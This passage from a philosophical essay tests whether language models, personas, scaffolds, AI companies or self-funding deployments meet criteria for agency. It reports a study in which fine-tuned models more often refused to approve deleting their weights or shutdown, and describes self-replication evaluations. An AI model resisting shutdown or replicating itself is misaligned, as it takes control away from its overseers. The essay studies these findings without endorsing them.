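
Barandiaran and Lola Almendros later applied the 2009 criteria to language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024; published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2025). They conclude that a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT fails the individuality condition. They also find that it fails the normativity condition and partly fails interactional asymmetry.

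Their argument about individuality is that people build the model, store it and supply everything it runs on. The model's own activity neither produces it nor affects it, since the weights don't change in use. By contrast, a bacterium that finds sugar uses some of it to build more of itself.

They admit, however, that it is "difficult to tell" what the system is. It could be the text that the computer turns into numbers and processes. It could be the transformer (the type of neural network used in most language models), which they describe as a set of operations that blindly transform any input. Or it could be the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. A conclusion about one of these may not apply to the others, and there are more candidates.

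To check each candidate for closure, we need to know what keeps it going and whether it helps keep those things going.

| Candidate | What keeps it going | What it helps to keep going | Individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage and backups | The model's answers, but not the storage | No |
| Single forward pass | Weights, chips and the text so far | The next pass | No |
| Conversation | The user, the weights and a server | Its own text | No |
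| Persona | Training, and earlier text in the same voice | Later text in the same voice | No, but it resembles a habit |
| Scaffold with persistent memory | The operator's servers and software | Its own notes and plans | Usually not |
| Hardware | Power, cooling and technicians | Whatever it computes | No |
| Population of copies | Operators who make and host the copies | Nothing in one another | No |
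| Developer with its models | Staff, customers, investors and suppliers | Wages, computing power and new models | Perhaps, but it includes people |
| Deployment that pays for its own servers | Its earnings and a hosting company | The hosting it runs on | Possibly |

### Files, chips and copies

A model's weights stay unchanged when nobody uses them. If a disk fails, the operator restores them from a backup without any help from the model. A forward pass lasts only a moment, and it contains no loop because each layer feeds the next but no later layer supports an earlier one.

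Hardware wears out, and computing does nothing to repair it. Hardware also doesn't divide into units that match anything we would want to call an agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a company may send successive parts of one conversation to servers in different states, while a single chip handles many conversations at once.

Copies of a model don't sustain each other either. If an operator deletes one, the rest keep running. A large model can help produce a small one when developers train the small model on text the large one wrote. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples of reasoning for this purpose. But the small model does nothing to sustain the large one, so this is more like reproduction than like a cell repairing its membrane.

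### Conversations and personas

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a thread. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as the thing users talk to partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently across conversations. A thread can survive a switch to another model halfway through, as long as the new model takes over the earlier text.

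Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks this continuity is an illusion, because only a transcript and similar weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored intermediate results connect the steps much more richly. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier processing (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), and each connection carries 128 numbers.

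They are probably right that a conversation holds together better than Birch allows, but it can do so without sustaining itself. Each forward pass reads the text and adds to it, which forms a loop. If the passes stop, however, the text stays in storage, and the user can continue the conversation a month later. The weights don't depend on the text at all.

A persona is a character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin consider personas serious candidates for minds because researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to particular characters. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also give it an "evil" character that appears in unrelated conversations.

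A persona comes closer to meeting the individuality condition than a conversation does, because Barandiaran and Almendros allow an individual to be a self-sustaining network of habits. Habits grow stronger with use and fade without it. Similarly, a model that has written ten pages as a pirate is likely to go on as a pirate, because those pages influence each new word. But the effect lasts only while the pages are in the context window, and the ability to play a pirate, which comes from training, doesn't fade with disuse.

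Training can change what a model says it is, which is a reason to distrust its answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) made several versions of each of five models with publicly available weights. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues in which the model identified itself with one thing: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or plans. The original models said that an identical deployment elsewhere was themselves less than 1% of the time. The versions that identified with their weights said so 70% of the time, and those that identified with their running process never did.

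The training also changed the models' choices. The versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the originals when asked to approve deleting every copy of their weights. They approved a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would.

These were choices between written options in invented scenarios, so they don't show that any model would act to protect itself. But they suggest that one of the candidates could become more like an individual if a deployed system actually worked to preserve whatever it identified with, because that candidate's survival would then depend partly on the system's own activity.

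### Scaffolds with memory

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt that even a model with a scaffold has a stable identity. They think an agent should be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognizable as the same agent during a task and across sessions, and consistent in its behavior. They argue that a language model makes this difficult because it keeps no record of earlier exchanges, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can alter what it does, and it interacts with the world only through text. A scaffold reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. For example, two agents may share a model and parts of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are two separate agents.

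Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that humans and corporations also vary. They argue that a person persists regardless of how others describe them, and that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices, whereas rewording a prompt can change a language model agent's identity.

Much of this has little bearing on the individuality condition, which requires that a system maintain itself, not that an observer be able to recognize it again. Bacteria also behave partly at random, yet they are individuals. The point about memory matters more, because an operator can swap one memory store for another and leave both the model and the old store intact.

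Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Unlike an ordinary conversation, a scaffold that takes notes has a plan that guides the system's actions and depends on them to last. The context window fills up during a long task, so the plan will drop out unless the system keeps copying it into new summaries.

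In many scaffolds, the summarizing program is fixed software that would keep working if the plan vanished. But suppose an engineer removed that software, so that the only instruction to write summaries was in the summaries themselves. The summaries and the process of writing them would then each depend on the other to continue. This seems to satisfy clause 1(a) of the 2009 definition, although it is hard to believe that a self-copying summary is an individual. Montévil and Mossio's test would probably exclude it, because the summary is only one constraint, and the weights and other software that do the copying come from outside.

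### A person with a machine

*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) argues that a person and a device can together form an agent that meets all three conditions. The two must continually influence each other, as they do when someone works through a problem on a computer and each step depends on the one before. Tomczyk concedes that only the human part maintains itself and supplies the goals, but she thinks it doesn't matter which part of the system does these things.

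If an individual is a set of processes that sustain one another, a person and their laptop aren't one individual, because the person survives losing the laptop and the laptop stays as it is when the person leaves the room. Tomczyk borrows from Fred Cummins the idea that an agent's boundaries depend on the observer's perspective. Cummins says that if we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, the warming comes from inside the system and the cats together pass as an agent. But moving the boundary like this could turn almost anything into an agent, and the individuality condition exists to prevent that. The kitten needs its mother, but she can live without it, so they don't form a single closed system.

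Barandiaran and Almendros make the weaker, more plausible claim that a person working with a language model can have a new kind of agency, which they call "midtended", because the model helps form the person's intentions as well as carry them out. Midtended agency could greatly change what people do without creating a second individual.

### The company loop

A developer together with its models is a better candidate. Customers pay to use a model, and the developer spends the money on the staff, chips and electricity it needs to train a successor, which brings in more revenue. If the cycle stopped for long, the staff would leave, the servers would shut down and the old models would lose their customers to rivals.

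Models now do part of the development work too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

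These are Anthropic's own figures. The 80% covers merged code that the company can trace to Claude, while its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim. Claude can also write most of the code without making most of the decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

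Some processes in the loop might continue without the others. Claude's code presumably speeds up Anthropic's development of its next model, but it isn't yet indispensable, since the company's engineers wrote almost all the code themselves at the start of 2025. Revenue is harder to do without, although money from investors can replace it for a while.

Other businesses have the same revenue loop. A bakery's ovens bake the bread that pays for new ovens, and even if we counted the bakery as an individual, we wouldn't count the oven as one. Unlike an oven, an AI company's current product also helps design the next one, but it is still only one part of the loop.

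If there is closure here, it belongs to a group that includes people. Tomczyk discusses an objection to all such groups from John Mingers, who argues that a self-producing system has to produce its own components. A company doesn't produce its employees, who can leave whenever they like and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. For example, an order leads to an invoice, which leads to a payment. Mingers replies that Luhmann never explains how one communication could produce another without people to think and write.

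Language models weaken that reply. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes, including those Claude wrote, so one message can now lead to another without a person writing either. These exchanges are examples of what Mingers found mysterious, but they don't vindicate Luhmann's whole theory, because people still set the goals and run the business.

Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence, which excluded the hunters and cooks, would probably exclude a company too. But Stapleton and Froese observe that institutions are independent of the people who pass through them and can even face their own members in court, and they think such institutions may fit the criteria.

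If a company is an individual, a model in it is like an enzyme in a cell. An enzyme can do indispensable work and help to make more enzymes, but the cell is the agent. This could change if people no longer took part in making new models. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and says that current technology can't yet do this. The system that produces new models would then consist mainly of models, training software and computers. It would still need chips and electricity from outside, as a cell needs food.

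### A deployment that pays its own way

A much smaller loop would be a single deployment that earned money and used it to rent the servers it ran on. If it stopped earning, the hosting company would cut it off and erase its files. People would still run the hosting company, but they would be part of the system's environment, as the food supply is part of the protocell's.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models for some of the abilities that this would require. *RepliBench* (2025) evaluated five models on 20 groups of tasks related to self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, or in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments, and the institute concluded that they didn't pose a credible threat of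 self-replication.

In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, two newer models reached success rates of more than 60% on self-replication tests. The institute still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen any model try spontaneously. The tests measure separate abilities in simplified settings, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could support itself for months. The results predate the models of 2026, which are considerably more capable.

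To be an individual, a deployment would have to keep itself running by paying its bills and replacing whatever failed. Copying itself wouldn't make it one. A computer worm can copy itself onto thousands of machines without maintaining any of them, and a mule is clearly an individual even though it usually can't reproduce.

Such a system could still be precarious even though its weights don't decay by themselves and a copy stored elsewhere could start again after any interruption, because the individual would be the running system and not the file. Similarly, some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years and then grow again, but the growing bacterium is still an individual.

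However, a bacterium makes its own enzymes and membrane, whereas the deployment would rent or copy almost everything it needed. It would control an account and some files, and the rest of its machinery would belong to somebody else. That might be enough for the 2009 definition, but not for Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, because the deployment has no metabolism.

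## What it means to be the source of an interaction

An individual can be passive in much of what happens to it. A kitten being warmed by its mother maintains itself but does nothing to bring about the warming, so it fails the condition of interactional asymmetry. But physically, the warming involves both animals, because the mother loses the heat that the kitten gains. We therefore need some difference between them other than the exchange of heat to identify one as the source of the interaction.

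Summaries of the condition often leave this difference vague. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the condition as being "capable of initiating actions", which presupposes that we already know which events are actions. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* adds that an agent resists the tendencies of its surroundings when it needs to. McGann, in *Situated Agency*, takes the condition to separate what an agent is responsible for from what just happens. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a more exact account, and considered an energetic and a statistical one before settling on one based on modulation.

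### Supplying the energy

On the energetic account, the source of an interaction is the side that gathers and channels the energy for it. Kauffman thinks of agency this way, as do Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno. A cell can pump ions because it uses reactions that release energy to drive reactions that absorb it. A bacterium also does this kind of work when it swims towards food, but not when it drifts on a current.

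An agent can be the source of an interaction without supplying the energy for it, as a gliding bird shows. Suppose a 1 kg bird would sink through still air at 1 metre per second. It needs about 10 watts to stay at the same height, and air rising at 1 metre per second supplies all of it. The bird still uses its wings to steer to a particular place.

A defender of the account could say that the small amount of energy in the wing movements is the true cause of the flight. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that this relies on a different notion of causation, because nearly all the energy still comes from the wind. They are right. The wing movements matter because of what they control, and their energy is a poor indicator of what they control.

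### Predicting what happens next

On the statistical account, the source is the side whose changes come first and help to predict changes on the other side. One common measure is transfer entropy. In its simplest form, with S as the system's present state, E as the environment's present state and E′ as the environment's next state, it is

influence of S on E = U(E′ | E) − U(E′ | E, S)

where U is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about E′ once we know what stands after the bar. If a hand flips a light switch at random half the time, the lamp's present state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. Knowing what the hand does removes that uncertainty, so the hand's influence on the lamp is 1 bit. The lamp's influence on the hand is zero.

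Barandiaran and colleagues object that such measures usually assume stable statistics and nearly linear relationships, which living systems often lack. As a counterexample, they compare a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with one who falls off it. From 20 metres, both spend about two seconds in the air, where gravity and air resistance govern almost everything. The dive differs from the fall mainly in the split second at the edge, which a statistical measure would probably miss.

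They concede that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference, so the example mainly shows that the measure is impractical. A deeper problem is that something can help us predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, deal with this problem by intervening. They simulate a row of cells, each in one of two states, which update by fixed rules that depend on their own state and their neighbours'. A stretch of ten cells serves as the agent and the rest as its environment. They flip one cell and compare the result with a run in which they leave it alone. X is the average share of the environment that a flip inside the agent affects, counting only the cells and times it could reach, and Y is the corresponding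 share of the agent that a flip in the environment affects. Their directionality ratio is

α = (X − Y) / (X + Y)

If X is 0.3 and Y is 0.1, α is 0.5, so more of the influence runs outwards.

This type of experiment could in principle handle the diver, by altering the signals to the diver's muscles at the edge and checking whether the dive still happened. But LuValle and colleagues warn against using α as a test of agency. A negative value only means that the environment influences the agent more than the agent influences the environment. They also construct controllers with identical information measures but opposite results. For example, a heating controller wired backwards responds to the thermometer as reliably as a normal one, but heats the room when it is already hot.

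They prove that successful regulation needs some causal information, provided that the challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and can't affect the output by another route. Causal influence is therefore necessary for this kind of regulation but not sufficient for agency. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand which ten cells are the agent, so the method assumes individuality.

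### Changing the terms of the interaction

Barandiaran and colleagues choose a weaker notion than causation. An agent modulates its coupling with the environment, which they express in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

- S is the state of the agent, such as the position of the diver's limbs, and E is the state of the environment.
- dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which these states change, and F and G are the rules that give the rates.
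- Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which the rules operate, including constraints inside the agent and inside the environment.
- p stands for the conditions in Q that the agent changes (∈ means "belongs to"), and Δp is the change.
- H is the rule by which the agent's state produces this change, and T is the interval during which it does so.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is asymmetrical because it contains S but not E.

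Before the dive, the diver's feet press on the rock and the rock presses back. This contact is p. Gravity also belongs to Q, but the diver can't change it. During T, which lasts perhaps a third of a second, the diver's leg muscles contract and the feet leave the rock. F and G then operate without the support of the ground, and the diver falls. The dive counts as an action even if the diver does nothing more, because the equation for Δp applies only during T.

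Under this account, a gliding bird is also the source of its interaction with the wind, because it changes the angle of its wings, which is one of the conditions that determine how the wind moves it. It does not matter where the energy comes from. In passive osmosis, by contrast, the cell does not change the permeability of its membrane, so Δp is zero.

The equations distinguish a dive from being blown off the cliff, where the wind changes p, but not from every kind of fall. A hiker who steps backwards over the edge while taking a photograph changes p with their own muscles, just as the diver does. Barandiaran and colleagues would leave this case to the normativity condition, since they say that a proper action is also aimed at an outcome and that asymmetry doesn't fully cover this. They are less careful in their table of cases, where they justify the "yes" for both the tremor and the bacterium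 by calling the system the "energetic and dynamic source" of its movements, even though they had just found both the energetic and the dynamic accounts inadequate.

The name "asymmetry" is a little misleading. The condition requires the agent to modulate its coupling with the environment, but it doesn't matter much whether something in the environment does so too. When two people dance, each is part of the other's environment and both constantly modulate the interaction, yet both are still agents.

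An unequal exchange isn't enough to make an organism the source of an interaction either. *Pregnant Agencies* argues that if matter and energy flowed evenly and without constraint between an organism and its environment, the organism would not distinguish itself and would dissipate once outside conditions stopped supporting it. This is a good reason why an individual must constrain its exchanges. But a membrane with fixed permeability already constrains them, and modulation requires the constraint to change.

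McGann concludes from the modulation account that agency emerges in the interaction between agent and environment rather than inside the agent. The diver example partly supports this. The same leg movements in the middle of a field would only be a hop, so the surroundings help determine which action takes place. But McGann also accepts that agency belongs to the individual, because it is the individual's state that changes the terms of the interaction. So the example gives no reason to treat the cliff as a joint source of the dive.

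### Parameter or variable?

A mathematical model describes how its variables change while its parameters stay fixed. The modulation account depends on this distinction because it requires the agent to change a parameter of the coupling. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses which quantities to treat as parameters.

A cell that takes in a dissolved substance shows why this is a problem. Let c be the concentration inside the cell, e the concentration outside, k the permeability of the membrane, and r the volume of the cell divided by the volume of the surrounding liquid. Then

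dc/dt = k(e − c)
de/dt = −rk(e − c)
Δk = H_T(c)

Here c plays the part of S, e the part of E and k the part of p. If the cell closes some of its channels when c gets too high, it modulates the coupling. But another modeller could describe the closing of the channels as a continuous process, dk/dt = h(c, k), and count k as part of the cell's state. If S* stands for c and k together, the model becomes

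dS*/dt = F*(S*, e)
de/dt = G*(S*, e)

The new model has no separate equation for modulation, and its two remaining equations treat the cell and the environment alike. Yet the cell is the same, and both models can make the same predictions about it. This holds even when permeability changes suddenly, since h can be very large for a very short time.

This undermines an ambition of the 2009 paper, which is that its definition could be applied almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables and parameters and identify any agents in it. The choice of which quantities are parameters and which are variables already helps to decide whether the model contains any modulation. Other formalisms have a similar problem. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) represents an interaction as (S, A) → S′, where S is the agent's internal state, A is its chosen action and S′ is the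 state after the environment responds. The asymmetry comes from A, which the modeller assigns to the agent from the start.

### Possible repairs

Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that some constraints can't be rewritten this way because they are non-holonomic. A holonomic constraint is an equation that relates positions to one another (and perhaps to time). For example, a pendulum of length L satisfies x² + y² = L², so we can describe its position with one angle instead of two coordinates. No such equation describes the diver's relation to the cliff edge, because the rock can stop the diver from moving down but not up.

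This doesn't solve the problem. A modeller can treat the rock as a very stiff spring that pushes back only when the diver's feet press into it. Contact then follows from the diver's position and needs no separate parameter. Non-holonomic constraints are also common in systems that nobody would call agents. A ball rolling across a table without slipping obeys one, and if it rolls off, it has the same relation to the table's edge as the diver has to the cliff's.

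Another suggestion is to look for a difference in complexity between the mechanisms that generate the behaviour and the coupling. But a regulator can be very simple, as LuValle and colleagues point out, and a complicated machine may do very little to its surroundings.

A related attempt uses integrated information, which roughly measures how far the behaviour of a whole exceeds what its parts would do separately. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) models an agent and an environment that influence each other equally strongly, but only the agent has connections back to itself. When the coupling between them is weak, the agent alone is more integrated than the two together near the model's critical point, where its behaviour changes abruptly. When the coupling is strong, the two together are more integrated. The measure therefore detects an asymmetry even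 though neither side has a stronger effect on the other. But it finds a boundary, which is closer to individuality than to modulation. If it were used to measure agency, a bird could count as less of an agent because it interacted more strongly with the wind, which would be odd.

Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint distinguishes k from c better. A channel affects the flow of ions and stays the same while many pass through, so it is a constraint on that flow even if a modeller writes k as a variable. Modulation would then mean changing a constraint on an exchange. This makes the distinction depend on timescales that experimenters can measure. However, the definition doesn't clearly exclude a hurricane, because the storm's winds raise waves that outlast individual gusts and affect evaporation.

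### The link with norms

Barandiaran and colleagues think that further progress will most probably require connecting asymmetry with normative regulation. Their full definition already connects the two by requiring the modulation to help maintain the system. In the membrane example, we can ask whether the change in permeability depends on the cell's organization and helps keep the cell going, and the answer is the same however we write the equations. But asymmetry is then no longer an independent condition. If only changes that serve the system's norms count as modulation, the tremor fails the asymmetry condition as well as the normativity condition.

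A later study of self-maintaining habits in a simulated robot also emphasizes how these two conditions interact. Its third criterion is "norm-driven modulation" of the agent's interaction with its environment, so the norm has to guide the same modulation that makes the interaction asymmetrical. On this stronger reading of normativity, the kitten fails the normativity condition too. The study argues that some of the habits are individuals and can adapt to changes in a way that benefits them. It compares the habits with two forms of chemotaxis to examine what kind of adaptation this is.

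Egbert, in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a minimal model of metabolism to study metabolism-independent chemotaxis, in which a bacterium responds only to chemicals in its environment, and metabolism-based chemotaxis, in which it responds only to how well its metabolism is doing. Egbert found that the basic version of each fails to prolong survival in some situations. A bacterium that ignores its metabolism may keep seeking a chemical it can no longer use, and one that ignores its surroundings can't respond to a poison until it has begun to suffer harm.

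Both bacteria change how they interact with their environment, so both satisfy the equation for Δp. They differ in which parts of S affect H. In the metabolism-based form, the condition of the metabolism helps determine the change, so what is good or bad for the cell can affect how it swims. In the metabolism-independent form, the change may benefit the cell but does not depend on whether it does. The second bacterium still seems to be the source of its own swimming. The asymmetry condition should therefore require only that the system itself changes constraints on its exchanges, and the normativity condition should address what guides those changes.

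Accounts also disagree somewhat about which part of an agent should do the modulating. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* recommends a model in which a minimal agent has a regulatory subsystem that does it, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole agent to be involved. The equation for Δp is compatible with both positions, since H may depend on all of S or on a few molecules. The positions are also closer than they look, because Barandiaran and colleagues objected to a subsystem with a fixed norm, and their bacterium swims using a specialized subsystem that its metabolism modulates.

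## Whether language models and their scaffolds are sources of their interactions

Interactional asymmetry is the only one of the three conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet. They still call the models "fundamentally reactive", and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model runs only when a prompt sets it going, and it then waits for the next prompt.
2. It has no internal state. Processing a text leaves no trace in the model, apart from the output that software feeds back into it.
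3. From the prompt onwards, it follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its next output.
4. A system like this responds to an interaction and isn't the source of it.

They add that the model has no norms of its own to guide the interaction, but that point belongs to the normativity condition.

They then concede that a model influences its own later course, because each output becomes part of the next input. A scaffold can greatly increase this influence, and a well-designed one lets the model partly change the conditions that determine its course.

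On the 2009 account, only an individual can meet the asymmetry condition. Asymmetry is still worth testing separately, because a deployment that paid for its own servers might be an individual, and we would then need to know whether it was the source of what it did.

### Triggers

Organisms respond to triggers too. A Venus flytrap usually closes after an insect touches its hairs twice within about 20 seconds, and a person may dive off a cliff because a friend shouts "jump". On the modulation account, neither trigger prevents the organism from being the source of the interaction, as long as the organism's own state then changes the conditions of that interaction.

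A bacterium in a uniform liquid, with no gradient to respond to, keeps swimming and changes direction every second or so, whereas a model does nothing between prompts. However, a scaffold can set a timer that starts the model again without a person prompting it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, note that even advanced scaffolds need an initial prompt. But a bacterium doesn't start itself either, since it comes into existence when its parent divides. If being started from outside ruled out asymmetry, nothing would have it.

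Some models also have a little control over when an interaction stops, which matters because the 2009 paper allows that an agent need only be able to end a coupling. A chatbot ends each answer by producing a special marker, and the software then stops running the model. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, although those users could immediately start new ones.

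### State

The second premise is true of the weights, which don't change in use, but false of a running system. In engineering, a system's state is what we need to know about it now to predict how it will respond to future inputs. For a model halfway through an answer, this includes the text so far. Stored intermediate results also carry over from one step to the next, as Barandiaran and Almendros themselves imply in a footnote.

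They suggest asking ChatGPT to think of a number and keep it secret. It may reply that it has chosen one when no chosen number exists anywhere. The text doesn't contain one, and if we run the model twice from the same text, it may "reveal" 7 the first time and 4 the second. If a person had chosen 7, their later answers could depend on that choice. The same is true of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, if it wrote down the 7 and the software kept those steps. The experiment therefore shows how much of a chatbot's state is in its text, not that it has no state.

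A scaffold's memory is part of the system, so writing to it changes the system's state even though the model stays the same, just as saving a document changes a laptop's state but not its processor. Perrier and Bennett object that adding a memory store doesn't help, because memory is "just another form of context" and the model itself never changes. Their more useful point is that a scaffold's memory depends heavily on how it is managed. If the user decides which old notes go back into the context window, the user controls much of the system's state, whereas a system that searches its own notes and picks some to read has more control over what it does next.

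### Fixed paths

Barandiaran and Almendros undermine the third premise later in their paper, where they criticize the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine text according to probabilities. They point out that a human being could also be described as a collection of probabilistic processes in neurons, and argue that what matters is how the processes are organized. The modulation account is consistent with this, since its equations give fixed rules for the diver as well. Randomness wouldn't make a system the source of its behaviour, because picking tokens at random only makes the output harder to predict.

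The concession about feedback also needs qualifying, because feedback alone is not enough for even partial asymmetry. When a model adds a word to its text, it changes its own state, S, but modulation requires a change in p, the conditions that determine how the system and its environment affect each other. A model that writes a novel without outside input changes S many thousands of times and may never change p.

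Barandiaran and Almendros list five ways in which engineers extend language models: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and interaction with other agents. A plan or self-evaluation changes only S unless the system acts on it. Tools matter most here, because they determine what the system can read and affect.

### A scaffold that looks after a code repository

Suppose a scaffold maintains a code repository, the shared store of files that make up a program. S is the scaffold's context and stored files. E is the repository, which several programmers also edit. The conditions p are the scaffold's open connections to other services and the schedule on which it checks the repository.

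The scaffold checks the repository every 60 minutes. During one check, a test fails, and the scaffold finds a note from the previous day that the same test had failed after somebody changed the login code. The scaffold then shortens the interval between checks to 5 minutes and opens a connection to the server that records logins.

The three equations of the modulation account fit this case as follows:

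- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E): test results and new code enter the context, depending on what is in the repository and what the scaffold looks at.
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E): the repository changes as the scaffold and the programmers edit it.
- Δp = H_T(S): during the few seconds T, the model processes the note and the test result and issues the commands that change the schedule and open the connection.

A programmer may edit the repository during those few seconds, but the edit can't affect the commands, because the scaffold doesn't read the repository again until it has issued them. The failed test does help cause the change, but only because it is already in the context, just as the diver has already seen the water.

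The change alters the coupling. If a programmer introduces a fault at a random moment, the next check comes 30 minutes later on average when the scaffold checks hourly, but only 2.5 minutes later when it checks every 5 minutes. The new connection also gives the scaffold information it couldn't get before. If an engineer had shortened the interval instead, the change in p would have come from E, as it does when the wind blows someone off a cliff.

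To test whether the change depends on S, an engineer could save the whole system just before the change, delete the previous day's note from one copy, and run each version a hundred times. If the scaffold usually shortened the interval with the note and rarely without it, the note would be part of the explanation. Such a test is much easier than returning a diver to exactly the same state a hundred times.

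The modeller still has to make some choices. If the schedule is a stored file, it belongs to S and the equation for Δp becomes part of F, as happened with the permeability of the membrane. The boundary of the system is also open to dispute. If the scheduler runs on the operator's computer and the operator can refuse a request, we might count the scheduler as part of the environment. The scaffold can then only request a new schedule, and whether it gets one also depends on E.

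The mapping also does not distinguish initiative from obedience. If the user had typed "check every five minutes", the context would have contained that instruction, and the change would still have depended on S. This seems right, since a person who obeys an order is still the source of their own movements, and whose goal those movements serve is a separate question about norms.

But the condition is easy to meet. Suppose a ten-line program checks the repository more often after a failed test. It changes p in a way that depends on its state, even if that state is a single number. So the example supports the claim that a scaffold can modulate its interactions, but gives little reason to call the scaffold an agent.

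### From a bare model to a group of agents

The answer depends on which system we ask about:

| System | What starts a run | What carries over | What it can change about the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model, one forward pass | A request | Nothing, unless software keeps it | Nothing |
| Chatbot | A user's message | The conversation | When its answer ends |
| Reasoning model | A user's message | The conversation and, during the answer, its written steps | When its answer ends and how long it works first |
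| Scaffold with tools | A user, a timer or an outside event | Context, notes and files | What it reads, when it runs again and what it connects to |
| Group of agents | Any of these, or another agent | The members' contexts and shared files | The same, and how many agents work on what |

A reasoning model can solve much harder problems than a chatbot that answers immediately, but it has only slightly more control over its interaction with the user. Tools make a larger difference to control, because a scaffold that searches for a file, reads it and then decides which file to open next chooses part of its own input.

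Agents in a group can prompt one another, so the group can keep running without new prompts from outside. This answers the first premise only if the group is the system. If the system is one agent, the other agents belong to its environment, and their messages are outside triggers. A group whose agents prompt one another also may not modulate anything. Two models that exchanged messages forever on a sealed computer would be active, but they would have no coupling with the outside world to modulate.

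### How long can they work?

Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to judge whether scaffolds could operate even "as if" they were agents, partly because errors can build up when no person corrects them. In their example, a robot cook that gets 98% of the recipe right could still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a task has a 98% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is about 36%.

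Systems have since become much better at long tasks, partly because they often find and correct their own errors. The best-known measure is the research organization METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's values as of October 6, 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 16 hours or more for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, but notes that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

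These figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and if we require an 80% chance of success, its horizon falls to about 70 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results depend more on how researchers analyse them as models approach the limit of the task set. The human times are probably too long, because the people who do the tasks know less about them than professionals who regularly do similar work.

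According to METR (2026), a 12-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a system can replace with a 50% success rate, not to how long the system can work alone. The system usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR tests most models inside its own scaffold, so those results measure the combined performance of model and scaffold.

A system can also have a fairly long time horizon with almost no control over its interactions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests a recent OpenAI model without letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. The model's 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although the estimate is rough and the tasks differ from METR's. A model that answers straight away doesn't choose what to read or when to run again, so the horizon must measure something other than asymmetry.

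Directly measuring how long systems run without supervision wouldn't settle the matter either. A computer can calculate digits of pi for months without changing how it interacts with the world, while a diver can change that interaction in a fraction of a second. Better evidence would be a record of how often a system changed what it read, when it ran and what it connected to, along with experiments testing whether those changes depended on its own state.

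### Passive text and human conversation

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue more broadly that language models are not linguistic agents as humans are. On their enactivist view, language is something people do together, and a collection of text is only a partial record of it. An utterance deals with a tension between the people involved and leaves something for the others to take up. They argue that language in this sense requires embodiment, participation and precariousness, and that language models have none of these.

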